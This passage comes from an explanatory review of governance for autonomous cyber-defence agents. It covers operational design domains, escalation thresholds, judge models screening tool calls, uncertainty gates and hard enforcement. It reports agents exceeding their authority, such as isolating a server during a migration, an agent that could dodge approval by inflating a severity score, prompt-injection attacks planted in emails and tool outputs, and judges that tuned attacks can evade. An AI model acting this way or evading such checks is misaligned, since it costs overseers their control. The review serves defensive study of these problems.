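Necessity means choosing the least disruptive response that will work. For the login case, Kang and colleagues list several options milder than revoking everyone's credentials, such as slowing repeated attempts, asking for further proof of identity, or blocking only the sources of the attempts. A governance layer can rank these by disruption and send back a proposal that skips the milder ones. It cannot easily determine whether a milder one would have been enough, because that depends on how the attacker reacts. Designers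 could make the agent start with the mildest response and escalate only if the attack continues. That is sensible against password guessing, where another minute usually matters little, but dangerous against ransomware, which can encrypt many files in a minute.

The layer can protect outsiders by refusing any command whose target is not on the organisation's list of its own machines and accounts. This duty is the easiest to enforce, but the check misses commands that harm outsiders through the organisation's own systems. For example, if a hospital's agent blocks an outside laboratory's address at the hospital's firewall, the laboratory can no longer send test results. Yazdinejad and colleagues would therefore make an agent ask for authorisation, or switch to a mode with less authority, when an action affects another organisation's systems. To apply that rule, the layer also needs a list of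 the outside connections that other people depend on.

Privacy limits depend on labels that mark sensitive data. An agent might search system logs freely but need permission to open a session that contains medical records. Checking a label is trivial, but somebody has to label the data and keep the labels current, and the safe default is to treat unlabelled data as sensitive. An agent built on a language model needs limits on what it reads as well as what it does, because the text it reads may go to an outside company that runs the model.

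Fairness is harder to check because unfairness may not show in any single action. One measure is the wrongful-block rate, the share of legitimate sign-ins that the agent blocks. Suppose the agent blocks 20 of 10,000 legitimate sign-ins by office staff and 10 of 500 by contractors abroad. The rates are 0.2% and 2%, so a contractor's legitimate sign-in is ten times as likely to be blocked, even if each block looked reasonable by itself. The governance layer can compare the rates every month and, if the gap is too wide, require approval for blocking overseas sign-ins until someone finds the cause.

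The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend monitoring agents for signs of bias, but they set no measure or tolerance. Any measure would require someone to establish which blocks were wrongful, and it would miss users who give up without complaining. In small groups, one mistake has a large effect on the rate, adding 2 percentage points when there are only 50 sign-ins. The organisation must also record each user's group, which may conflict with its privacy limits.

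### The law on striking back

The rule against acting on other people's machines also has legal force. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing computers without authorisation, and being attacked does not give the victim that authorisation. Stener's *Delegating Hacking Back* explains that the act bars private organisations from "hacking back" and leaves them dependent on overburdened law enforcement. Congress has twice declined to amend it, citing concerns over attribution, foreign policy and immunity.

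Attribution is especially difficult for an autonomous agent. Attackers often work through hijacked machines, so the address in a log may belong to another victim, such as a dentist's surgery. Aspen Digital's *So You Want to Hack Back* warns that even a counterattack on the right target can damage uninvolved systems connected to it and provoke retaliation. An agent that responds in milliseconds has no time to investigate who owns the machine or what a counterattack might cause.

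Defenders have much more freedom on their own networks. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that many organisations lawfully monitor and block malicious traffic there, and contrasts this with operations on someone else's network. According to another Lawfare article, however, the term "hacking back" now also covers victims who rearrange their own network to make an intruder's work harder. A decoy server fits that description and stays on the defender's network, but a decoy file that runs code on the thief's computer would be much harder to justify.

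In August 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum creating a programme to disrupt foreign criminal groups with help from private firms. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), executive directors from the Justice and Homeland Security departments will lead it. NPR's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026) reports that the memorandum leaves the anti-hacking laws unchanged and that only companies with a federal contract can take part. The memorandum seems designed to bring their work within those laws' exception for law enforcement, but ComplexDiscovery points out that no court has tested this.

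Even a contractor's agent could not safely choose its own targets under this programme. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* explains that the programme excludes groups that are part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction. Intelligence analysts must judge whether a group fits that description, because it cannot be determined from logs. A separate bill, described in the Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks*, would revive for hackers the "letters of marque" that once licensed private ships to seize enemy vessels. Unless such a law passes, a company's governance layer should refuse commands against outside machines, however strong the evidence looks.

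### A test for autonomous cyber weapons

Governments have more legal room to act abroad, and their systems need a different test. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes one based on "meaningful human control". It defines an autonomous cyber weapon as a state-authorised system that selects its own targets and actions without real-time approval of each engagement. This definition excludes a company's agent but could cover a government's defensive agent.

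The framework scores a system from 0 to 1 on five questions, then takes a weighted average:

control score = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

U is how well the state understands the system, P is how well it can predict its actions, O is whether it can override them, T is how much time it has to intervene, and A is whether it can audit them afterwards. The score must reach a threshold:

threshold = 0.7π + 0.3(1 − 1/R)

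Here π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target is civilian. R is the minimum acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm, which Nayak and colleagues set at 15. The two terms represent the requirements in the law of armed conflict that attackers distinguish civilian from military targets and avoid disproportionate civilian harm. At π = 0.85 the threshold is 0.875, and at π = 1 it is 0.98.

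Eleven past operations that governments or security companies have attributed to states scored between 0.19 and 0.66, so all of them failed. Nayak and colleagues also looked for a government defensive system to score, but none of the publicly disclosed systems they found met the definition. Each one detects attacks and raises alerts, while an analyst still authorises every action. This is evidence that governments have so far kept people in the loop in the systems they disclose, though secret systems may differ.

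They therefore invented a defensive system. It has undergone a public legal review, has a real-time kill switch, and may not disrupt or destroy anything outside the state's own networks. The legislature reviews its logged actions within 30 days. They gave it a score of 0.91, which passes when π is at most 0.90 and fails for wholly civilian targets such as hospitals.

Even that limited pass is fragile. Three instances of a language model independently scored the same system between 0.80 and 0.82, which would pass only if π were below about 0.77. Nayak and colleagues accept that the pass is their weakest claim and describe all their weights and scores as illustrative. The failure against wholly civilian targets also follows largely from the formula, because at π = 1 its standard is perfect marks on four of the five questions.

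Nayak and colleagues point out that the average also lets high scores in areas such as logging make up for a low score on override. A system with perfect marks on everything except override, where it scores 0.60, gets 0.88 overall and passes at π = 0.85. Nayak and colleagues therefore also check each question separately. Designers of a company's governance layer should do the same, and let any single limit block an action instead of adding everything into one score.

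### The Security ODD

SecODD, the framework in which Kang and colleagues describe the migration incident, is meant for the agents that ordinary SOCs might run. It borrows an idea from self-driving cars, whose makers declare an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as motorways in dry weather. A Security ODD declares the conditions in which a cyber-defence agent may act.

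Formally, it is a set of permitted combinations:

ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P

A is the set of asset types, T the time windows, D the levels of data sensitivity and P the possible responses. The product A × T × D × P contains every combination of the four, such as (office laptop, normal operation, internal data, isolate). Three asset types, three time windows, two data levels and four responses give 72 combinations, and the organisation decides which to allow. It can, for example, let the agent isolate a laptop at any time but a database server only at night.

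Kang and colleagues give an example for a company's SOC.

| Dimension | Permitted | Forbidden | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Machines not in live use; test accounts | Administrative roles on live systems; customer-facing services | The agent may isolate or revoke permitted assets; forbidden ones need two approvals |
| Times | Supervised normal operation; approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migration, deployment and change freezes | The agent may only advise if information about planned changes is missing or out of date |
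| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data; trade secrets | Sessions that touch sensitive data need explicit authorisation beforehand |
| Responses | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the organisation; change policy across several organisations | A forbidden response costs the deployment its due-care status |

"Forbidden" in the assets row means only that the agent may not act alone, since two people can still approve the action. The table also has a gap, because the assets row lets the agent revoke a test account but neither list of responses includes revoking a single account. A program needs a rule for such cases because it can't guess what the company meant, as a human reader can. The safest rule is to refuse whatever the list does not expressly permit.

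A fixed list may be too rigid in a severe attack, so the framework adds an exception predicate, Φ(ω, c), which is a yes-or-no test. Its inputs are ω, the proposed combination, and c, the context the system can observe, such as the severity of the incident or the freshness of an attestation (cryptographic evidence that software is genuine and unaltered). In the paper's example, a severe ransomware indicator and a fresh attestation together may temporarily permit isolating a live machine that the fixed list would protect.

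The formal definition does not quite match this example. It applies Φ to combinations that already belong to the Security ODD, while the example uses Φ to admit one that does not. The example works if the rule is:

the agent may act if ω ∈ ODD, or if Φ(ω, c) is true

The agent also has a control state, which sets how much authority it has at that moment.

| Control state | What the agent may do | Example |
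|---|---|---|
| s₀, advisory | Propose an action for a person to approve | A playbook awaiting an analyst's approval |
| s₁, reversible automatic | Act alone if it can undo the action within a set time | Quarantining one machine |
| s₂, high-impact automatic | Act under advance authorisation, with a compulsory review afterwards | Freezing a service account on a critical system |
| s₃, halt | Almost nothing; the agent is suspended | |

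Alarms, human overrides and problems with software updates can change the state. An organisation that uses s₁ must carry out a risk assessment and maintain its logging, override and rollback arrangements. For s₂ it also needs formal authorisation and independent validation. SecODD adds an estimate of whether a qualified person could intervene in time, along with rules on evidence and a formula for accountability.

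Kang and colleagues evaluate the framework by applying it to two invented incidents, the migration and the mass lockout. For each, they identify the control state, check the action against the Security ODD, review the evidence about each party's duties, test the due-care conditions and propose remedies. They make clear that the resulting passes and failures are illustrations, and they took no measurements in a working SOC. The exercise reasonably tests whether investigators could use the framework, but it cannot show that the framework would prevent errors.

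### The migration incident under SecODD

In the migration incident, the agent isolated a critical server that supported a customer-facing service while an approved file migration was under way. Under the example table, actions on customer-facing services need two approvals, and the permitted times for action exclude migrations. A governance layer with those limits and accurate information could have stopped the agent on either ground.

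The organisation in the scenario had looser limits, which let the agent contain threats on the critical server and did not cover the migration window. Kang and colleagues conclude that the isolation fell outside the domain. An auditor who knew about the migration could conclude this afterwards, but a program checking the proposal at the time would probably have classified the situation as normal operation and allowed the isolation.

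The paper proposes three remedies. The agent should recommend actions rather than take them when information about planned changes is missing. It should need two independent signs of ransomware before containing anything, and it should lose its authority to act automatically after repeated false positives on the same class of critical asset.

The advisory rule works well if the change calendar is offline, because a program can detect that. It works less well if the calendar is online but someone forgot to enter the migration, because the calendar looks complete and the agent keeps its authority. For its most important servers, an organisation could close this gap by requiring positive confirmation, such as a daily entry from the server's owner stating that no bulk file work is due. This is tedious, so it is probably worth doing for only a few machines.

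The exception predicate could undo even a well-designed limit. Suppose the organisation had entered the migration window correctly and had also adopted the paper's example of Φ. The agent would misread the mass renaming as a severe ransomware indicator, and the attestation would be fresh because nobody had tampered with the software. Both of Φ's conditions would be met, so it would permit the isolation that the migration window was supposed to prevent. The same misreading would lead the agent to propose isolation and trigger the exception that allows it.

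The attestation does not help, since intact software can still misinterpret its input. Φ should instead depend on evidence that the original alert did not use. Kang and colleagues require two independent indicators, which would serve this purpose if the requirement also applied to Φ, but independence is easy to overestimate. Two independent indicators that each wrongly fire in 1 of 100 file migrations will both fire in about 1 of 10,000. But if both count renamed files, they will tend to fire together, and the rate will stay close to 1 in 100. A better second indicator might be a ransom note or an attempt to delete backups. The exception could also require that the change calendar show no migration under way.

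The paper's classification of the incident is also inconsistent. It places the agent in s₁ (reversible automatic), but the agent isolated the server and froze a service account, and the paper uses freezing a service account on a critical system as its example of s₂ (high-impact automatic).

The label changes the result of the audit. In s₁, the incident passes the human oversight test because people could have overridden the agent quickly enough. In s₂, actions that affect identities or customer-facing systems need approval from two people, and nothing in the scenario suggests that anyone gave it. Under this stricter label, the incident would therefore fail on oversight as well as on the Security ODD.

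The error is easy to make when a playbook bundles a mild step with a serious one. A governance layer can avoid it by giving the whole playbook the state of its most serious step, or by ruling on each step separately, as with the payroll clerk's laptop. Separate rulings are usually better because they let the quick, mild step go ahead.

### Owners, thresholds and expiry dates

Someone has to write these limits, answer for them and revise them. Many organisations have not yet done this. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) cites a survey in which 39% of organisations used generative AI for security work informally, with no policy. It proposes a table with one row for each workflow in which an AI's mistakes could be damaging or hard to reverse. For the workflow behind the migration incident, a row might look like this.

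| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Ransomware containment on application servers |
| Autonomy | Read logs: independent. Isolate a server: conditional on a current change calendar. Freeze a service account: supervised |
| Accountable person | Head of server operations |
| Gate | The on-call analyst approves account freezes and can reconnect a server |
| Residual risk | A mistaken isolation interrupts a customer service; the agent may isolate only one server before asking |
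| Re-evaluation | After two mistaken isolations in a quarter, after a change of model, and in any case on 31 March 2027 |

Zeltser separates authority (what an agent may do) from autonomy (how independently it may do it). Autonomy has five levels. At "manual" a person does everything, and at "advisory" the agent only recommends. At "supervised" it acts once a person approves, at "conditional" it acts alone within set limits, and at "independent" it acts alone and a person audits the results. The biggest step is from supervised to conditional, because the agent no longer needs approval for each action.

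In an article for SANS, a security training organisation, Zeltser also divides actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, so that one agent can have several levels. An agent that removes phishing emails might read mailboxes on its own but need approval to delete anything. Moving suspect emails to a recoverable quarantine would make mistakes reversible and allow the agent more independence. Containment fits these categories less well, because isolating a server would presumably count as writing, as would editing a spreadsheet. An organisation would need finer categories for its defensive agents.

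The table is weaker than a Security ODD as a specification, because a program cannot enforce a term like "conditional" until someone writes down the conditions. Its strength is that each row has an expiry date, after which someone has to review it. An agent that earned its autonomy with one model should not keep it automatically with the next. The two methods work well together because the table records who granted the authority and the Security ODD gives the governance layer something precise to enforce.

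Neither method determines how good an agent must be before it gets more authority. In 2023, Lohn and colleagues, writing for the Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) and Georgetown University, called for thresholds that would require an agent's capability and trustworthiness to match the risk of its decisions. They suggested that humans should be more involved when actions are complex or errors would be serious, and that thresholds might vary with the threat, like the American military's DEFCON alert levels. They gave no figures, which was reasonable because they had found no such system in operational use.

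It is unclear which way a higher threat level should move the threshold. A fast attack makes waiting more harmful, which favours more autonomy, but a skilled attacker is also more likely to be feeding the agent false evidence. Lohn and colleagues mention that a defender might slow the network or switch to fully manual control during an attack so that people can keep up.

Yazdinejad and colleagues turn thresholds into a rule that a program can run:

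escalate if t > T, or confidence < τ_C, or risk > τ_R, or externality > τ_X

The agent must escalate once it has been acting alone for longer than T, when its confidence is too low, or when the risk or the effect on outsiders is too high. Operators and regulators set these thresholds, and the suggested way to test them is to count needless and missed escalations. The confidence threshold would not have caught the migration incident if the agent was sure that it was looking at ransomware. The risk and time thresholds depend less on the agent's judgement.

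A time limit is safer if it ends the agent's authority to take new actions but leaves existing containment in place until a person reviews it. If the isolation had lapsed after 15 minutes unless an analyst renewed it, the customers' service would have come back fairly soon. In a real attack, though, the same limit would reconnect an infected server whenever the analyst failed to answer.

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, issued in May 2026 with agencies from the other Five Eyes countries, is stricter than any of these schemes. The agencies want people to approve high-impact actions beforehand, with checkpoints wherever an error could do serious damage, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. They also say that organisations should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and that an agent should stop and escalate when it is uncertain. On a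 strict reading, this rules out most of SecODD's s₂, where the agent acts first and people review the action later. Advance authorisation might count as prior approval, but a blanket approval given months earlier is unlikely to account for later changes such as a migration.

The agencies also advise that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. An exception predicate Φ can unintentionally breach this if it relies on a severity score that the agent calculates, because the agent can then avoid the approval requirement by reporting a severe attack. A separate component should produce the score.

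In August 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which co-wrote the guidance, issued its own interim recommendations. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* (2026) reports that the NCSC asks organisations to assess how much autonomy an agent needs and to plan for likely failures. According to DIGIT, the NCSC is working with partners on formal guidance that will replace these recommendations.

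### When the limits are out of date

Fixed limits can go out of date because networks change every day. A team adds a server, a supplier gets a new account, or a migration moves from Tuesday to Thursday. A list of protected machines that was correct in January may include one that no longer exists and omit its replacement. Critics could reasonably argue that a capable agent that responds to the current situation will make better decisions than one bound by a document from last quarter.

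SecODD limits the agent to giving advice when the context is missing or out of date. Outdated limits then slow the response, but the agent does not gain authority over things its owners never considered. If a new server is missing from the inventory, the agent can still report an attack on it and recommend isolation. This seems right as a default, because the alternative is to let the agent decide how far its own authority extends.

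The restriction can still be considerable. If the change calendar is unavailable for 2% of the year, the agent will be limited to advising for about 175 hours. An attacker may also strike during those hours, or cause them by taking the calendar offline. Someone who can edit the calendar could enter a false maintenance window on the night of the attack. The calendar therefore needs the same protection as the governance layer, and a gap in it should trigger an alert.

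Advice also need not be the fallback for every machine. On expected cost alone, the agent should act without waiting if:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the probability that the attack is real, L is the extra damage from waiting for an analyst, and C is the cost of a mistaken isolation. Suppose waiting would add £20,000 of damage, and a mistaken isolation costs £50,000 for a customer-facing server and £200 for a laptop. If the calendar shows no planned work, p might be 0.9. Isolating the server then avoids an expected £18,000 of damage at an expected cost of £5,000, so the agent should isolate it.

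If the calendar is unavailable, p might fall to 0.5. For the server, the expected benefit is then £10,000 and the expected cost £25,000, so the agent should only advise. For the laptop, the expected cost is £100, so isolating it at once is still clearly worthwhile. An organisation can work this out in advance for each class of machine and write the answers into the Security ODD, so that the agent loses its authority over critical servers but keeps it over laptops when the calendar is unavailable.

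## Checks on each proposed action

A fixed limit covers a class of actions, so it can permit an action that is wrong in a particular case. Suppose a company's Security ODD lets the agent isolate any office laptop. While investigating a phishing email sent to a payroll clerk, the agent proposes to isolate the finance director's laptop. The Security ODD permits this, even though the director never received the email. The agent may have followed an instruction that an attacker planted in the email, or it may have confused two machines.

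A governance layer can catch some of these errors by examining each proposal on its own. It can use a judge model to check whether the proposed action fits the assigned task, or an uncertainty gate to check whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. The first check would give good reason to block the isolation of the director's laptop. The migration incident needed something more like a gate, because isolating a server fits the task of stopping ransomware, but the agent had misread the evidence.

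### A judge between the agent and its tools

*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (March 2026) sets out the Layered Governance Architecture, which puts a judge model between the agent and the software tools it uses. When the agent proposes a tool call, ordinary software inserts the call and the original task into a fixed prompt. The judge returns ALLOW or BLOCK with a one-sentence reason. Risky calls, such as running a command or writing a file, must pass the judge, while low-risk calls, such as reading a file, can skip it.

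The other layers limit the damage when the judge is wrong. A sandbox confines the agent's code to a sealed part of the operating system. Permission tokens are signed, expire quickly and cover only the current subtask. For a cyber-defence agent the tokens probably matter more, because containing an attack requires acting on machines outside any sandbox. A token for isolating one named laptop in the next five minutes cannot be used to revoke the payroll account, even if an attacker controls the agent. The last layer is an audit log.

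The benchmark for the judge has 1,081 tool calls, each paired with a task. Of these, 504 are legitimate and 457 come from attacks that plant instructions or false information in material the agent reads. The other 120 involve malicious plugins, which do their advertised job but also something harmful. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, generated the samples in Chinese and translated them into English. The table leaves out the plugin samples and gives the Chinese result before the English one in each cell.

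| Judge | Attacks blocked | Legitimate calls blocked | Median delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 95.8% / 94.3% | 27.5% / 29.2% | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% / 97.8% | 37.5% / 37.7% | 0.6 / 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5% / 95.0% | 34.1% / 23.7% | 2.0 / 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.2% / 98.5% | 9.7% / 20.1% | 0.9 / 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0% / 95.4% | 3.2% / 12.3% | 1.0 / 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then GPT-4o-mini | 91.9% / 92.6% | 1.9% / 6.7% | 2.8 / 3.0 |
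| Qwen3.5-9B, then Qwen2.5-14B | 95.6% / 94.7% | 6.0% / 9.7% | 2.7 / 3.0 |

Every judge used alone blocked at least 93% of the attacks, so the judges differ mainly in false positives. Llama-3.1-8B blocked more than a third of legitimate calls, which would make most agents unusable. GPT-4o-mini has the best single-judge figures, but it also generated the benchmark and may easily recognise its own legitimate samples.

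The last two rows show two-stage judges. The first model tends to block too much, and the second reconsiders only the calls that the first blocked. A call is stopped only if both models block it. This removes most of the false positives, but an attack gets through if either model misses it.

Malicious plugins were harder to catch. The three judges with a reasonable balance of errors blocked 75 to 94% of them. Llama-3.1-8B blocked 99% in the Chinese samples, but it also blocked 87.5% of harmless plugins. A malicious plugin's call partly fits the task, so comparing the two is less conclusive. A defensive agent could face the same problem with a firewall change that blocks an attacker's address but also opens a port nobody asked for. The English plugin results are probably also too high, because three judges did about 12 to 18 percentage points worse on 40 attacks originally written in English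 than on the translated ones.

A test of all four layers together used 100 English samples, with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge. It blocked 96% of attacks and 16% of legitimate calls (8 of 50). The median delay was about 980 milliseconds. The sandbox, tokens and log accounted for only about 18 milliseconds of that, so making the system faster requires a faster judge. When the researcher shortened Qwen3.5-9B's answers, its median delay on the Chinese samples fell from 1,981 to 303 milliseconds, and it blocked almost as many attacks.

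### How many blocks are real attacks

About half the benchmark's calls are malicious, but on a working network nearly all of them would be legitimate. This changes what a block means. If m is the share of calls that are malicious, I the share of attacks blocked and F the share of legitimate calls blocked, then:

share of blocks that are real attacks = (I × m) / (I × m + F × (1 − m))

If 1% of 10,000 calls are malicious, a judge that matches the better two-stage result (I of 92%, F of 1.9%) blocks 92 of the 100 malicious calls and 188 of the 9,900 legitimate ones. Only 92 of the 280 blocked calls, or about one in three, are real attacks. With the English false-positive rate of 6.7%, about one in eight are. If only one call in a thousand is malicious, about one in 22 blocked calls is a real attack, even with the false-positive rate at 1.9%.

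So an analyst who reviews every block would usually find that the blocked call was legitimate. The false positives also delay the defence. An agent that makes 500 legitimate calls a day would have about 10 blocked at the lower rate and 34 at the higher rate, and some of those would be urgent containment steps.

Lower false-positive rates are possible. Anthropic runs a two-stage judge in Claude Code, its coding agent, and tested it on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of calls, while the complete judge wrongly blocked only 0.4%. The tradeoff was that the complete judge missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. If 1% of calls were harmful, about two in three blocks would be correct at these rates. When harmful calls are this rare, reducing false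 positives raises the share of correct blocks much more than catching the last few attacks does.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its judge, because a persuasive one could lead the judge to a bad decision. It also withholds tool outputs, which can contain planted instructions. This is sensible for a coding agent, whose user has stated what they want. It is a problem in a SOC, where the reason for isolating a server is in the alerts and logs that the judge would not receive.

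In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge correctly classified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. In a SOC, a judge making the same error might treat an analyst's approval to isolate one server as approval to isolate the next.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later test in which the judge blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, while paid human testers blocked 13.6%. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which would surely include isolating a customer-facing server.

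Attackers who study a judge will do better against it. In the Layered Governance Architecture's main tests, attackers are assumed not to know which model they face. In a small extra trial with 30 samples written to evade judges, three models blocked only 50 to 63%. Anthropic asked Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to design attacks against Anthropic's judge. Anthropic then used some of the attacks to strengthen the judge, and the miss rate across all of them fell from 12% to 7%. An organisation that relies on a judge should repeat this kind of exercise, because a new version of the model may have new weaknesses.

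These tests all used general-purpose or coding agents, not agents that defend networks. This matters in cases like the migration incident, where the task was to contain ransomware on an application server and the proposed call was to isolate that server. A judge that compared only the task and the call would have allowed it. The judge would have needed the change calendar to assess the call properly. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports a similar limit in the agents themselves. Every model tested broke rules when its context lacked the facts that determined whether an action was allowed.

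### A gate that responds to uncertainty

*Agentic AI for Cybersecurity* (Kojukhov and Bovshover, February 2026) proposes a different check, which assesses whether the system has enough information to act. Several specialised agents examine the same incident. Some detect suspicious signals, others form competing explanations, and others add context such as a user's usual behaviour. The check, which the paper calls "meta-cognitive judgement", is then based on how confident the agents are, how much they disagree and how much harm a mistake could do.

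The gate has four possible outcomes. When an employee signs in from an unfamiliar country, the cause might be a business trip or a stolen password. The gate can let the system lock the account, defer the decision while monitoring continues, gather more evidence (such as whether the employee has used that device before), or escalate to an analyst. Unlike a plain threshold on one model's confidence, the gate also responds when several fairly confident models produce conflicting results.

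Kojukhov and Bovshover tested the idea with five simulated agents, covering network anomalies, machine behaviour, user behaviour, threat intelligence and fixed rules. Each agent gave a confidence score and a probability for every explanation. The researchers then removed some inputs, made agents contradict each other, altered the data as an evasive attacker might, and added outdated observations.

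An evaluation compared the gate with a single machine-learning model and a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) pipeline, which runs playbooks. All three had similar accuracy on clean data. At 30% noise, accuracy fell to about 0.61 for the SOAR pipeline and 0.74 for the single model, but stayed above 0.84 for the gate. The gate's false-positive rate was about 6 to 8% in login and phishing scenarios, lower than that of either alternative. The SOAR pipeline acted immediately in about 82% of cases, while the gate divided its decisions among the four outcomes.

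The higher accuracy is plausible but hard to attribute to the gate. The proposed system also had five agents where the single model had one, and combining several noisy sources usually improves accuracy by itself. Removing the gate lowered accuracy in a further test, which supports the design. But the paper does not explain how it scored cases that the system deferred or escalated, and a system that can leave out hard cases will look more accurate on the rest.

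The datasets are also old. CICIDS2017 is laboratory traffic from 2017, and NSL-KDD is a cleaned-up version, released in 2009, of data from 1998. Both contain network traffic, not email, so the phishing figures depend on the simulation. Outperforming a SOAR pipeline in these tests is weak evidence of better performance on a cloud network in 2026.

The gate could have helped in the migration incident. Suppose the five agents had given these probabilities that the server had ransomware.

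| Agent | Probability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Machine behaviour | 0.95 | Mass file renaming |
| Fixed rules | 0.95 | A rule that counts renamed files |
| Network anomalies | 0.70 | Unusually heavy traffic |
| User behaviour | 0.30 | The service account often moves files |
| Threat intelligence | 0.20 | No known malware or attacker address |

The average is 0.62 and the agents clearly disagree. A gate that required an average of 0.9 would not isolate the server yet. It could instead have the system open a sample of the renamed files, which would be unreadable after a ransomware attack but intact after a migration. The check might take ten seconds. If the files opened normally, the gate would defer and the customers' service would stay up.

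In a real attack, ransomware that encrypts 50 files a second would encrypt another 500 during those ten seconds. The delay seems reasonable for a server with good backups, but it might not be for one without them.

The two highest probabilities are not independent, because both are based on the renaming. SecODD's two indicators could fail for the same reason. If the other three agents had also relied on the renaming, all five would have reported about 0.95 and the gate would have isolated the server at once.

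An independent experiment confirms that agreement among detectors can mislead. Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, gave small language models the reports of four detectors on a corrected version of the 2017 dataset and falsified some of the reports. When the models only read the reports and gave a verdict, their accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.72 if one detector's reports were falsified, and below 0.1 if three detectors' reports were falsified in the same way. The models' written explanations showed that they mostly counted how many detectors agreed.

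Disagreement between detectors caused problems even when none had been altered. On 300 traffic records with such disagreement, one model declined to decide 63% of the time, although a simple weighted vote was at least 99% accurate. A gate built on such a model would send analysts many easy cases.

Zhang therefore added evidence that the detectors could not influence. When the detectors conflicted, or their majority verdict failed this check, the system compared the raw traffic with known examples of each attack and of normal use. Accuracy with three falsified detectors rose to between 0.84 and 0.88. A fixed rule used the new evidence at least as well as the language model did, unless most of the detectors were falsified. The improvement depends on the quality of the added evidence, and when Zhang corrupted that too, the system reproduced its errors.

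### Inside the agent's reasoning or outside it

Designers disagree about where these checks belong. Kojukhov and Bovshover treat governance as one of the agents' reasoning functions. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) go further and have the agent check itself. Before every important action, it reads the rules that apply, reasons about them in writing, and then proceeds, corrects its plan or escalates to a person.

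The rules have four levels. Global rules apply to every agent, workflow rules to everyone working on one process, agent rules to one role, and situational rules only in conditions such as an emergency. An action must satisfy every rule that applies, and if two conflict, the higher-level rule takes precedence. In a SOC, a global rule might forbid irreversible actions without human confirmation, and a situational rule might require approval for every isolation during a migration.

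Bandara and colleagues tested this on software that manages supermarket supplies. They ran four scenarios ten times each with different wording, and the agent decided correctly in 38 of the 40 runs. All 19 of its escalations were justified. Checking the rules added an average of 0.65 seconds per action, slightly less than most of the separate judges took.

The best argument for this approach is that an agent that understands a rule's purpose can apply it to cases its author did not foresee. Suppose a rule protects customer-facing services, but its list of protected systems omits a new login server on which they all depend. A program that checks the list would permit isolating the server, whereas an agent that reasons about the rule might realise that this would lock customers out. The agent can also look for a compliant alternative before proposing an action.

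The experiment does not really test this ability. In a scenario that Bandara and colleagues point to, the agent refused to contact an unverified supplier and chose a verified one. But the rules already limited contact to suppliers on the verified list, so an ordinary program could have done the same by looking up the name. In one of its two errors, the agent made the wrong decision about a $45,000 order, although the rules required human approval above $10,000. It had found the right rule but still reached the wrong answer, in a comparison of two numbers that ordinary code would always get right.

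They also argue from psychology that people follow rules more reliably when they have internalised them. The analogy is weak, and they concede that a language model reads the rules afresh each time and internalises nothing. Their only comparison was with an agent that had no governance, so the results cannot show that internal checks work better than external ones. They recommend a deterministic check as a backstop wherever an organisation needs certainty.

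The case for enforcement outside the model is that it still works when the agent's reasoning fails. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a prompt makes a forbidden action less likely but cannot stop the agent from taking it. In that paper's terms, compliance with the rule cascade is voluntary, because the instruction to consult the rules is part of the prompt and the agent could skip it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such rules "Pretty Please" policies and favours hard enforcement wherever a rule can be defined precisely.

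Experiments support this view, though they also show that prompts help a great deal. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), agents without the policy broke it in over 98% of episodes designed to tempt them. Claude Sonnet 5 with the policy in its prompt broke it in about 15%, and a separately trained guard model reduced this to about 8%. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, rules in the prompt cut violations in risky cases only from 95.3% to 40.7%, perhaps because the agents often could not see the facts that the rules depended on.

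*SOCpilot* (2026) comes closest to cyber defence. Language models from two providers proposed responses to security incidents under the same written policy and broke it at different rates. A deterministic check outside the models brought both rates close to zero without making the proposals less complete. However, all the violations involved actions that needed approval, and an approval requirement is about the easiest rule for a program to check. The test cases never triggered the policy's rules about compulsory steps or the order of steps.

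Checks outside the agent work in several different ways. A judge model is a separate language model, so a hijacked agent cannot rewrite it, but it still makes mistakes. *ActPlane* (2026) compared external checks on coding agents, using rules from real software projects. A language model that ruled on each call and a program that matched patterns in commands each detected only 34 to 40% of violations, while enforcement in the operating system detected 77%. The operating system probably did better because it can check what a command does, even when the command's text looks harmless. Translation errors may explain some of the remaining misses, since another model had to turn the written rules into enforceable ones.

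Hard enforcement can keep an agent within its permissions without ensuring that a permitted action is right. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) describes an external monitor that kept every deletion within the permitted scope but could not check whether a deletion within that scope was right. The same limit applies to the migration incident, because the agent had permission to isolate the server.

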